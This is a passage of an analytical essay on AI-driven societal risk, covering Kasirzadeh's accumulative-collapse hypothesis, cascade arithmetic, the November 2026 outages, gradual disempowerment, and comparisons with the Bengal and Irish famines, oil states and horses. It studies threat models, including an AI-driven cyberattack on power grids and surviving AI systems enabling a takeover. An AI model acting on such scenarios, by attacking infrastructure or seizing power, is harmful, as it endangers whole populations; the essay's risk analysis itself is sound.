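Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another, so attempts to restore order fail. AI faults that hardly mattered in normal conditions now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

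Kasirzadeh writes that each risk makes the next one worse, but she describes the five risks mostly side by side and connects them only when the blackout begins. Readers have to supply several of the earlier links, including the one from insecurity to surveillance. This is a weakness because her hypothesis is about how the risks are linked. Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback applies here too.

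The trigger is also too large to illustrate the hypothesis's distinctive claim, that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society. An attack that blacked out three continents would be one of the worst disasters in history even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much difference the earlier erosion made. AI-driven attacks have at least become easier to imagine. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had used an open-source AI platform to automate various phases of cyberattacks, according to the Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

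### How slow erosion can end suddenly

A simple calculation is a better argument than the scenario for the claim that small shocks can cause a collapse. Suppose ten units, such as power stations or hospitals, each have a capacity of 100, and if one fails, the others share its load equally. If each unit carries 80, one failure raises the load on the other nine to about 89, and they hold. If each carries 92, one failure raises the load to about 102, which is over capacity, so the other nine fail too.

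| Load on each unit | Load on the others after one failure | Failures the group can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 | 3 |
| 80 | 89 | 2 |
| 88 | 98 | 1 |
| 92 | 102 | 0 |

The threshold is a load of 90 per unit, because nine units can carry at most 900 between them. If the load starts at 80 and rises by one point a year, a single failure does no lasting harm for ten years. In the eleventh year the same failure brings down the whole group. Before that failure, every unit is still working within its capacity, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would pass all ten.

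The collapse may not come straight away, either. If each of the ten units has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 18 per cent. A group that had crossed the threshold would therefore run for five to six years on average before its first failure. During those years people could still save it by bringing the load back down from 92 to 90, so the point of no return comes later than the threshold.

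The example also shows that connections can protect a system as well as endanger it. If the units were separate, each failure would remove only a tenth of the service. When the units share the load, a single failure causes no loss if the load is 90 or below, but brings down the whole service if the load is above 90. Whether AI makes society more fragile by connecting things depends on how much spare capacity it leaves.

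Real systems usually have defences that the example lacks. Many keep spare capacity, such as an eleventh unit that stands idle until another fails. Others have rules for shutting off part of the load. At a load of 92, one failure leaves nine units with only 20 more than they can carry, so an operator who cut off just over 2 per cent of the load would save the rest. Grid operators do this when they run short of power. Failure is permanent in the example only because it leaves out repair, whereas a real crew can often fix one unit before the next one breaks, or restart the whole group after a collapse.

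These defences can also fail. A backup that runs the same software as the main system may have the same bug, and a manager who has to cut costs may see an idle unit as waste. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on shared AI models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. In the example, three failures at once would bring down the group even at a load of 80.

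### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 tested some of these defences. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists them. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had an outage. On 17 November, some Apple and Marriott services failed, as did an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information.

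Many people suspected a common cause. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said its failure did not stem from AI or AI agents. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has connected that attack to the outages. However, the Washington Post reported that the homeland security secretary first repeated his officials' view that the events were unrelated, then passed on an unnamed adviser's belief that AI was responsible.

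The FAA failure is the closest to a textbook cascade. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports what the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a router that could not configure itself properly because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line, and he forced the installation through. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with messages. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the finding as preliminary.

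Bedford's account contains the first three of Kasirzadeh's stages and part of the fourth, since a local fault made a national system unreliable. But the FAA had a shutdown rule, which kept planes on the ground for more than four hours while technicians dealt with the fault. The contractor later asked the router's manufacturer to change its software. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights in the United States between that Friday and Sunday, by the Washington Post's count, but air traffic control and everything that depends on it survived.

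AI does have an indirect link to at least one of the outages. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations were rushing to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after patching. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

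Pressure to install software fixes quickly removes a defence that organisations used to have. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls that when he ran technology for the city of Chicago, and later for a hedge fund, he would let patches "bake in", waiting to see whether they broke anything for other people before he installed them. Now attackers may exploit a flaw within days, so waiting is also dangerous. There are also far more fixes to install. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November.

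This is fairly good evidence for one part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. The people who used AI to look for flaws were trying to make software safer, but they still took away some of the time organisations had relied on to avoid mistakes. The evidence for the rest is much weaker. Officials linked only the NSA outage to this kind of patching. Some failures caused trouble well beyond the organisation where they began, but investigators found no chain from Microsoft to the FAA or from the FAA to the banks. MISTER requires failures to spread from one sector to the next and grow as they spread. In November several large systems failed in the same week, apparently by coincidence, and their operators restored them.

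### Breaking down is not the same as ceasing to serve people

This hypothesis is easily confused with gradual disempowerment because both involve slow change and many AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds to the confusion by using "accumulative" for risks that lead to gradual disempowerment and "decisive" for rapid systemic collapse, which would put much of Kasirzadeh's scenario in the category she was arguing against. Kulveit and colleagues cite her hypothesis as related work, but in their scenario systems keep working and stop serving people, whereas in hers the systems break. In theirs, the power stays on and the trains run on time, while the economy produces less and less for anyone who can't pay.

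The two accounts therefore need different evidence. Twenty years without a serious outage would count against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis but not against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, and it might encourage people to hand over even more to AI systems. The remedies can also conflict. Letting AI systems run and repair a power grid could make it more reliable, but would leave fewer people who understood it. Training staff to run the grid by hand would help with both problems, although it costs money every year and its benefits are hard to see until something goes wrong.

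One kind of failure could also affect the other. A company that had replaced its engineers with AI would struggle to recover if the AI stopped working. But a breakdown would also make people necessary again, which would restore some of their bargaining power. A city whose automated water system has failed needs plumbers and has to keep them fed. A serious but survivable failure might even interrupt gradual disempowerment, though it would do terrible harm.

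### Whether the collapse could be permanent

The threshold for the ten units can be calculated from the load and the capacity, but nobody has calculated one for a society. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of her thresholds to other work and suggests researchers might set them using risk assessment, past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. But public trust has no agreed unit, and there is no way to work out how much lost trust does as much damage as a million lost jobs. Without thresholds, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because whenever a society survives a shock, a defender can say the threshold must be higher.

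Kasirzadeh answers the complaint that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate how the harms interact. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case for monitoring the everyday use of AI, where harm may build up through repetition even if no single event clearly breaks a requirement. These are sensible research plans, but they aren't yet evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers could test a weaker version now. If resilience is falling, failures should spread to more sectors than they used to, and similar failures should take longer to repair. Either trend would be worth knowing about, even if it weren't evidence about extinction.

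For the hypothesis to hold, recovery must also fail everywhere. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the globe. This example shows how fast harm can spread, but not that recovery would fail. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, helped by vaccines that were distributed through the same global connections that had spread the virus. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the failure of recovery as a separate step that needs its own argument.

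Suppose the world is divided into twenty regions, each with an 80 per cent chance of never recovering, which is extremely pessimistic. If their fates are independent, the chance that none recovers is only about 1 per cent. A much higher figure would require a common cause that blocks recovery in every region. MISTER contains two candidates, engineered pathogens and war. But the pathogens play no part once the blackout starts, and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain how the wars would ruin every region permanently. Like Critch's scenario, the hypothesis is more convincing as an account of why societies might become worse at preventing other disasters.

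A permanent collapse is even harder to explain if it destroys the AI infrastructure too. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and a blackout of many months would shut most of them down. In gradual disempowerment, people's loss of influence lasts because AI systems keep doing the work and outcompeting them. That pressure would be gone after a general collapse, when survivors would have to grow food and keep order themselves and nobody would be outbidding them for land to build data centres. Something else would have to prevent recovery permanently, such as lasting environmental damage or a shortage of fuels and ores that people could reach with simple tools. Kasirzadeh doesn't argue for any particular obstacle.

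A partial collapse could last longer. An army or a company might keep its own power stations, factories and AI systems running while everyone else lost theirs. Whoever controlled those systems could then dominate the survivors for a very long time. But the lasting harm would come from the surviving AI and the people or goals directing it, so the outcome would resemble a seizure of power or a takeover more than the accumulative collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

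## Famine as a historical comparison

In a general collapse, people go hungry because farms, lorries and power stations stop working. If gradual disempowerment caused starvation, it would do so while all of these kept running. Something close to this has happened before. In some of the worst famines on record, merchants kept buying and selling food throughout, and some shipped it out of districts where people were dying.

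In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explained that people can starve even when their country has enough food. To find out why someone is starving, one has to ask what that person could normally exchange for food and what went wrong with the exchange.

### What a day's work buys

Sen uses "entitlement" to mean the goods that a person can legally obtain by growing, working, trading or receiving transfers. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) gives the clearest version of the theory. Everyone has an endowment, which includes land, tools, skills, the ability to work, and citizenship of a state that pays benefits. People can turn their endowments into goods at certain rates, such as the yield of a field, the daily wage, the price of rice and the level of unemployment benefit. The endowment and the rates together determine which combinations of goods a person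 can get. If none of these includes enough food, the person will starve unless somebody offers charity. A famine occurs when this happens to a great many people at once.

People can go hungry because food prices rise faster than wages, whether or not the food supply has fallen. In an invented example, a farm labourer's daily wage buys 3 kg of rice, enough for six people at half a kilogram each. The price of rice then triples, while the wage rises by a quarter. A day's work now buys 3 × 1.25 ÷ 3 = 1.25 kg, enough for two or three people. The labourer works as hard as before and earns more money, and the calculation does not include the amount of rice available.

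In a normal year, a sharecropper may be just as poor as a farm labourer, but gets a share of the crop instead of a wage and can eat it without going to market. Sen points out that barbers, rickshaw-pullers and weavers are in the labourer's position, because they also have to sell something before they can eat.

Prices can rise this much without a bad harvest if other people have more to spend. Suppose 100 kg of rice reaches a market each day. Labourers spend 50 rupees on it and townspeople spend 50, so rice costs 1 rupee a kilogram and each group takes home 50 kg. Then the townspeople get better jobs and spend 200. If the daily supply stays the same, the price rises to 2.50 rupees a kilogram and the labourers' 50 rupees buy only 20 kg. In a 1985 lecture, *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen called this kind of famine a boom famine, because it happens while the economy as a whole is growing.

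In a slump famine, by contrast, people lose their incomes and food prices may hardly move. Adam Smith described a version of this in *The Wealth of Nations*, in a passage that Sen quotes. When the money available for wages shrinks year after year, people who lose better jobs crowd into the worst ones and drive down the pay, until "want, famine, and mortality" spread from the poorest upwards. Smith was describing a country in decline, but an AI economy could combine the same collapse in demand for labour with the rising prices of a boom.

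### Bengal in 1943

The Bengal famine of 1943 is Sen's main example of a boom famine. The official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen used the same method and estimated around three million.

The famine followed several shocks to the food supply. Japanese forces took Rangoon in March 1942, which ended rice imports from Burma. In October a cyclone hit Bengal, followed by floods and a fungus disease. The winter rice crop, by far the largest of the year, was 17 per cent below the average of the previous four years. Meanwhile the British were spending heavily on airstrips, barracks and munitions. According to Developing Economics' *Amartya Sen's Work Shows Us the Human Cost of Capitalist Development* (2023), this spending pushed up food prices much faster than farm wages.

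A maund of rice, about 37 kg, cost 13 to 14 rupees in Calcutta in December 1942, 21 by March, more than 30 by May and 37 by August. In October there were reports of 80 rupees in Chittagong and 105 in Dacca. Landless rural labourers suffered most. Fishermen also starved, because they lived by selling fish to buy rice, a cheaper source of calories, and the price of fish had fallen relative to rice. Peasants with their own land did better, at least according to Sen.

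The state looked after the people whose work it needed. Calcutta produced much of India's war supplies, and official policy gave the city's food supply a very high priority. By the end of 1942, schemes run by employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. From March 1943 the government bought rice for the city in the countryside at the market price, however high, and prices there rose very sharply. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta, where charities and later the government gave them meals. Every kitchen served at the same hour so that nobody could eat twice. In October, relief organisations removed 3,363 bodies from the city. At the end of that month the government decided to move destitute people out of Calcutta.

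Some official measures had made matters worse before the hunger began. Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, describes how officials took rice out of coastal districts and requisitioned or destroyed boats, to keep both from a Japanese invasion force that never came. Boatmen and fishermen lost their livelihoods, and moving rice became more expensive. Neighbouring Bihar banned food exports without a permit. In July, Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet in London for grain. The cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Colombo for further instructions. In September it refused to divert ships before the next Indian harvest.

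Relief eventually reached the districts, and an outstanding winter crop brought down prices. By then cholera, malaria and smallpox were spreading among weakened people, so deaths peaked in December 1943, after the worst of the starvation, and stayed high well into 1944.

### How short of food was Bengal?

Sen calculated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. After he added wheat and allowed for population growth, supply per person was still about 9 per cent higher than in 1941.

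The comparison with 1941 is less reassuring than it sounds. Sen's two percentages imply that supply in 1941 was about 16 per cent below the five-year average, and a year that bad would have reduced people's stores of old rice. Officials could only guess how much was left. Henry Braund, Bengal's regional food commissioner, later called the position at the end of 1942 precarious. The harvest figures are also unreliable. Peter Bowbrick, Sen's most persistent critic on Bengal, notes that sample surveys ranged from 47 to 153 per cent of official estimates, and that nobody conducted such surveys of the province's rice until after the famine. A 5 per cent difference in supply means very little if the figures may be wrong by more than 20 per cent.

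Ó Gráda offers a better test, because it doesn't depend on the harvest figures. If there was enough rice and speculators were hiding it, searches should have found it. In June 1943 the government sent thirty thousand temporary workers to search the countryside, and in August nearly three thousand officers inspected 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. They found stocks, but almost no surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice, so the authorities could evidently catch hoarders of sugar and flour. Prices also fell less in early 1944 than they should have if traders had then released large hoards.

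Ó Gráda concludes that food was short, though nobody can say by how much. One estimate at the time put the gap at about a million tons, in a province that needed around nine million. He thinks Bengal could have coped with a gap that size in peacetime, and mainly blames the decision to put the war first. Bowbrick gives more weight to the shortage itself, and adds in his account of rice prices that the government's own grain purchases were a major reason for the 1943 increases. In contrast, *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* reports that later work has largely supported Sen.

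Ó Gráda probably has the better of the argument over supply, but his version still leaves Sen's main point standing. A shortage of around a tenth doesn't explain why some people ate normally while others ate nothing. It does matter for the remedy. Where food is sufficient, moving it or giving people money may be enough, but a real shortage calls for imports too. (Sen recommended imports in either case, since extra supply lowers prices whatever raised them.)

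Osmani reviews Sen's critics and finds that most of them have mistaken a framework for a hypothesis. Sen defines famine as a widespread failure of entitlements and looks for the cause in what people own or in the rates at which they can exchange it. Food shortages can still cause famine under this definition, which covers crop failure as well as inflation. Osmani's defence is convincing, but if every famine is an entitlement failure by definition, the theory can describe how AI might starve people without being evidence that it will.

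Three other criticisms matter for AI. Utsa Patnaik objected that Sen concentrated on the months before the famine, although food production per person in Bengal had fallen by about 30 per cent between the wars and had already left the peasants dangerously exposed. Alex de Waal found that people in African famines often choose to go hungry rather than sell the animals or tools they will need afterwards, and that disease and upheaval, rather than lack of food, explain many of the deaths. According to *The Economics Book*, Stephen Devereux argued that the theory misses the political causes of famine. Osmani answers that the framework can accommodate history and long-term choices, though he concedes to de Waal that it was never meant to explain who dies once a famine is under way. Devereux's objection seems the hardest to answer, because prices and wages explain why Bengal's labourers could not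 buy rice but do not explain why London did not move the ships.

### Ireland in the 1840s

The Irish famine began when a blight ruined part of the potato crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. About a million of Ireland's roughly eight and a half million people died, and at least another million emigrated. Most of the dead came from families of labourers and smallholders who lived almost entirely on potatoes. Many of these families also raised grain or a pig, but sold these to pay the rent.

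Ireland continued to export food during the famine. Sen calls it the most spectacular case of food moving out of a famine region, which happens when buyers elsewhere can pay more than the hungry. The exports alone can't explain the famine, since by 1847 Ireland was importing much more grain than it exported, but they continued through the terrible winter before large imports arrived. In a 1980 essay that Marc Bellemare quotes, Sen describes reports of markets full of meat, bread and fish amid the distress. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official in charge of relief, took such reports as a reason to insist that Ireland draw on its own resources.

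The economist David Ricardo had seen the flaw in this reasoning a generation earlier. During an Irish famine in 1822, a member of Parliament argued that people could not be starving in a country with a surplus of food. Ricardo drafted a reply, which he never delivered, arguing that Ireland could have "a glut of corn, and a starving people" because wages there followed the price of potatoes. When the potatoes failed, a labourer's pay could not buy grain, however much of it there was.

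The government's record in the 1840s is mixed. It bought American maize, then employed hundreds of thousands of people on public works at wages that often failed to keep up with food prices. In the summer of 1847 it tried soup kitchens, which at their peak fed about three million people a day. This was remarkable for a state of that period, and it showed that the government could reach the hungry. It closed the kitchens that autumn and passed the cost of relief to Irish ratepayers. A new law also denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so families had to give up their land to get food.

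Something similar happened in Bengal without such a law. Ó Gráda reports 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and nearly 23 per cent of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. A family that sells its field to get through one year cannot farm it the next, so a few months of high prices can do permanent damage.

### What would correspond to the labourer, the rice and the relief

The AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone comes close to making the comparison in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. She begins with a US senator who suggested to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he might have been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman intelligence a threat to humanity's existence. Many people on Twitter mocked the senator, but Whittlestone wonders whether the two dangers are so different. If AI did nearly all the work, people might have so little power that they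 barely controlled the resources they need to survive.

She takes the economic mechanism from Kulveit and colleagues and does not mention famine or Sen. *The Bengal Famine of 1943*, an unsigned page on Orange Pill Wiki, applies Sen's analysis to people's access to AI rather than their access to food.

The full comparison therefore has to combine Sen's theory with arguments that other people made for other purposes.

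| In Bengal | In an AI economy | Where the AI side comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A landless labourer who buys food with wages | Anyone who lives mainly on wages | Whittlestone; Kulveit and colleagues |
| Farm work, which bought less and less rice | Nearly all human work, mental work included | Kulveit and colleagues |
| City workers and war contractors with more to spend | AI companies bidding for land and energy | Kulveit and colleagues for the bidding; the likeness to a boom famine is an inference from Sen |
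| Governments in Calcutta, Delhi and London that could send food | Governments that could tax AI and support people | *If AI makes human labor obsolete, who decides who gets to eat?* asks who would decide; the likeness to famine relief is an inference from Sen |

The first two rows fit well if wages fall below what it costs to stay alive, which is a question for economic models. The last two rows need more care.

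Bengal's city workers could eat only so much rice. An AI company has no such limit and might keep buying land and electricity as long as another data centre brought in more than it cost, which would make AI a worse rival in this respect than any group of people.

The competition for food would also be less direct. A company that puts solar panels on a wheat field takes the land rather than the wheat, but less wheat can then be grown. Food would become scarcer as well as more expensive, so an AI famine might fit both Sen's theory and his critics' explanations. But AI could also make farming far more productive. If yields per hectare doubled, farmers could lose half their land without producing less food. Food would become unaffordable only if competition for land and energy raised its price by more than better farming lowered it, and Sen's theory gives no reason to expect that.

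Landowners would be better off than the smallholders of Bengal, who all had to sell at the same time. Ó Gráda finds that land prices there rose by less than the cost of living, so the money from selling a field bought less than it would have before the war. AI companies competing for land would push its price up, so an owner who sold could live on the proceeds for longer. But most people in rich countries own little land beyond what their home stands on, and many own none.

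The largest difference is who the victims would be. Landless labourers were poor, scattered and easy for officials to ignore. An AI famine would threaten almost everyone who had ever worked for a living, including lawyers, police officers and the parents of government ministers. Sen's theory covers only legal ways of getting food, so it leaves out looting, although by March 1943 officials in Bengal were already reporting frequent raids on rice stocks. He remarked that famine deaths "can reflect legality with a vengeance", since the law protects the owner of the grain from the person who needs it. Enforcing that law against most of the population would be much harder, and would probably require either machines or police and soldiers who were not going hungry themselves.

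### How quickly famines come and how far they spread

Famines take months rather than decades. Rice prices in Bengal rose sharply in the winter of 1942, and starvation peaked by the third quarter of 1943. Famines are also hard to miss. In February 1943, district officers in Bengal reported people going without food. In April they expected a "major economic catastrophe", and in June they found people dead in the streets.

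Patnaik's criticism offers a closer parallel. If she is right, Bengal's peasants became more vulnerable over two decades, and then a shock killed them within a year. A slow loss of earning power under AI could end the same way, if people died from a bad harvest or a jump in energy prices that they would once have survived. This resembles Kasirzadeh's idea of small harms that prepare the way for a collapse. The parallel supports the view that the approach to disaster could be slow, but suggests that the disaster itself would be quick and obvious.

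Most famines have also been regional, though the Chinese famine of 1959–61 struck a very large country. Even within Bengal, nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths in the 1943 famine were in the east. That June, rice cost 30.5 rupees a maund in one Bengali market and 6.25 in Larkana, in what is now Pakistan. Grain from Larkana could have saved lives in Bengal, and emigrating to America saved many of the Irish during their famine. In a worldwide famine, there would be no unaffected region to import food from or move to.

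AI might cause a worldwide famine, because AI companies could bid for land and energy in every country that let them. High prices might then spread much further than they did in wartime India, where trade barriers confined them. But similar barriers could protect a country's food supply. Bihar banned exports to keep its food in Bihar, though the ban was disastrous for Bengal, and a country could likewise forbid AI companies to buy its farmland. The famine comparison gives no reason to think that every country would fail to do this. Such a reason would have to come from the argument that competition punishes countries that hold back.

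### What makes governments send relief

Drèze and Sen argue in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that modern production has made it possible, perhaps for the first time, to guarantee everyone enough food. Sen had already observed that welfare systems, rather than national wealth, kept the unemployed in Britain and America from starving, by guaranteeing a minimum to people with nothing to sell. If he is right, losing the ability to earn a living need not be fatal, which counts heavily against the claim that an AI famine would be unavoidable.

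Preventing it would still take more than handing out money. In the market with 100 kg of rice, the labourers had 50 rupees and the townspeople 200. To buy 50 kg again, the labourers need as much money as the townspeople. If the government prints the money, it has to give the labourers 150 rupees, and the price rises to 4 rupees per kg. If it taxes the townspeople instead, it only has to transfer 75 rupees, because both groups then have 125. But the richer the townspeople become, the more the government has to transfer. A ration that reserves 50 kg for the labourers works however rich the townspeople get. By the same logic, people competing with AI companies for a fixed amount of land might be safer with protected farmland than with a basic income, unless the income rose along with the companies' spending. Whittlestone has a related worry that a basic income gives people money without giving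 them power.

Whether governments would do any of this depends on their incentives. Sen's best-known argument is that famines are unlikely in democracies, because a free press reports the hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. Ó Gráda cites decent evidence for part of this from Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that Indian states with higher newspaper circulation and more accountable politicians responded more generously to disasters. But *The Economics Book* notes that the political scientist Dan Banik showed how starvation can persist in India despite a functioning democracy. Sen also warned that a press and an opposition good at preventing famines may do much less about ordinary, persistent hunger. This is a serious gap for AI, because a long decline would resemble persistent hunger more than famine, at least until the end.

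Both historical famines complicate the answer further, because the hungry had some representation but no power over the people whose decisions mattered most. Bengal had an elected assembly, where the opposition demanded in July 1943 that the government declare a famine. It also had newspapers, although wartime censors kept them from reporting the full extent of the cyclone damage until January. The Calcutta *Statesman* repeated the official line for months, then in August published photographs of the starving that made headlines around the world. Official relief in Calcutta began that month. But a cabinet in London made the decision about ships, and no Bengali could vote it out. Ireland sent about a hundred members to the Parliament that governed it, but they were a minority there, and few of the people who starved had a vote.

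Being useful to the authorities did not guarantee survival either. It protected Calcutta's war workers, as one would expect if implicit alignment is real. Amery knew that appeals to the war effort could persuade his colleagues, and told them that famine would endanger military operations and troop morale. He wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right to think the starvation of underfed Bengalis less serious than that of Greeks "from the war point of view". Bengal also needed farm labourers to plant and harvest its rice, but they starved anyway, because there were plenty of them and nobody had to keep any particular one alive.

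The comparison is therefore evidence against calling an AI catastrophe "unavoidable" only while somebody with food or money has a reason to share it. AI could weaken several of those reasons at once if it made workers unnecessary to governments, filled the news with whatever its owners preferred, and made protest easy to suppress. We can't tell from history whether it would, because no famine has happened under a government that didn't need any people to work.

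Relief would also have to last much longer. Britain kept its soup kitchens open for about six months during the Irish famine, whereas support for people replaced by AI would have to continue for generations, through recessions and changes of government. In Bengal, the next good harvest lowered the price of rice and gave labourers work again. After the Irish famine there were fewer labourers, and those who remained could eventually ask for better pay. Neither would help people replaced by AI, because a good harvest would not create work for them, and a smaller population would not make labour scarce if companies could always run more AI systems.

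## Other historical comparisons and the record of past catastrophes

No government has ever been able to do without its people, but governments that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals come closer than most. Kulveit and colleagues mention such governments only briefly. Drago and Laine base much of their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on them, with enough detail to show where the comparison holds and where it fails.

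### Governments that live on oil

Countries with valuable resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the "resource curse". The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. One explanation is that a government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, because people earn more when they have them, while a government that sells oil needs wells, a port and soldiers to guard them. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to end up in a similar position.

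Oil doesn't always have this effect. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) attributes such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's rulers faced a serious threat of subversion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over.

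Norway had other reasons to share its wealth. It had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil in 1969, with competent officials, working courts and a press that watched them. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works like oil, its effect on a country will depend heavily on the institutions the country has before the money arrives.

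Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue, and think the curse will have taken hold when tax figures resemble those of resource-rich states. But by their own numbers, oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and mining about a third of Congo's. These shares are almost the same but the countries' results are opposite, so the share alone is a poor warning sign.

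The main weakness of the comparison is that oil states still need people. Norwegians do nearly all the other work in Norway and pay taxes on their wages, so Norway isn't evidence that voters can control a state that doesn't need their work. Dictators with oil need soldiers and officials, and have to worry about revolts. Drago and Laine think AI would remove that worry, since a government could watch everyone and send drones against rebels. They add that oil, unlike AI, runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. These differences are good reasons to expect AI to be worse than oil, but they also mean that we can't use oil states to estimate how much worse. Drago and Laine reject the idea that the outcome is inevitable.

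### Horses and cattle

The bleakest comparison is with horses. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses, and others have repeated the idea since. For much of the nineteenth century, machines made horses more useful, because railways brought more goods to the stations and horses hauled them from there. Then lorries and tractors replaced the horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

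Tractors replaced horses once a tractor could do the work for less than the price of a horse's hay. Paying horses less could not have prevented this, because their owners already gave them only food and shelter. People also need a minimum to stay alive, so the same could happen to them if wages fell that far.

The horses' fate then depended on their owners, who bred fewer foals and sent many older animals to slaughter. The horses had no votes, no say in how many foals they had, and no savings to support them once their work was no longer needed. The comparison therefore fits people who have already lost their property and political rights, but it leaves out how they would lose them, which is most of what an account of gradual disempowerment has to explain. Horses also didn't die out, and several million live in the United States today, largely because people enjoy riding them.

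Kulveit and colleagues prefer a comparison with cattle. In their worst case, people live like animals on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand or influence. The horse is a better comparison in one respect, because farmers feed cattle in order to sell meat and milk, and nobody would have a similar reason to feed people in a fully automated economy.

### Groups that lost influence but survived

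Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of how a culture can flourish while having little influence. Many artists combine traditional methods with modern tools, digital media spread cultural knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures remain marginal in the surrounding states. Human culture could end up in a similar position if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

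A 2023 referendum in Australia shows how a group can have votes but little influence. About 60 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to put an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, into the constitution. Kuokkanen and Maddison (2025), in *Reclaiming democracy through Indigenous self-determination*, connect the result to a narrow idea of democracy, in which greater rights for one people look like special treatment and a threat to national unity. Indigenous Australians could vote, but they make up less than 4 per cent of the population, so other people decided the result.

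AI systems could not outvote people in this way unless somebody gave them votes. A more serious difference is that Indigenous peoples lost their influence because colonists took much of their land by force or fraud and epidemics killed a large share of them, in some places within a few years. The example shows that a people can live for generations with little influence over the state around it, but it is poor evidence that people could lose their influence peacefully.

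Matthew Barnett's example of aristocrats comes closer to a peaceful loss of power. He thinks they did not necessarily live worse as their relative power declined, and that people in an AI economy could likewise keep their property and live on it, as pensioners live on savings today. British landowners fit this account fairly well. They lost their hold on Parliament, and many sold their estates, but others had invested in railways, mines and city property or married into industrial fortunes.

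French aristocrats after 1789 and Russian ones after 1917 lost much more than British ones did, and many were killed. How much aristocrats lost depended a good deal on who took power from them. Britain's new rich wanted the law to protect property because they owned so much of it. Whoever controlled an AI economy might want that too, but might see no need to protect the property of people with nothing to offer in return.

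Aristocrats also started out among the richest people in their countries. Most people own little except their ability to work, which AI would make less valuable. Barnett's comparison is therefore a better guide to what might happen to large shareholders than to everyone else.

### Farming and industry

Farming and industry harmed many of the people who lived through their arrival, though later generations gained enormously. The poor health that came with farming lasted thousands of years, much longer than the harm from industrialization. During industrialization, machines put skilled workers such as handloom weavers out of business, and disease spread quickly in crowded cities. In the early 1840s, a child born in Manchester or Liverpool could expect to live less than thirty years, compared with about forty in England as a whole. Conditions improved in the second half of the century, when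 cities built sewers and many workers won higher pay and the vote.

Industrial workers recovered partly because factories needed them, which gave them bargaining power. AI could take that power away, and this possibility weakens the otherwise reasonable conclusion that AI will bring a few bad decades followed by great benefits.

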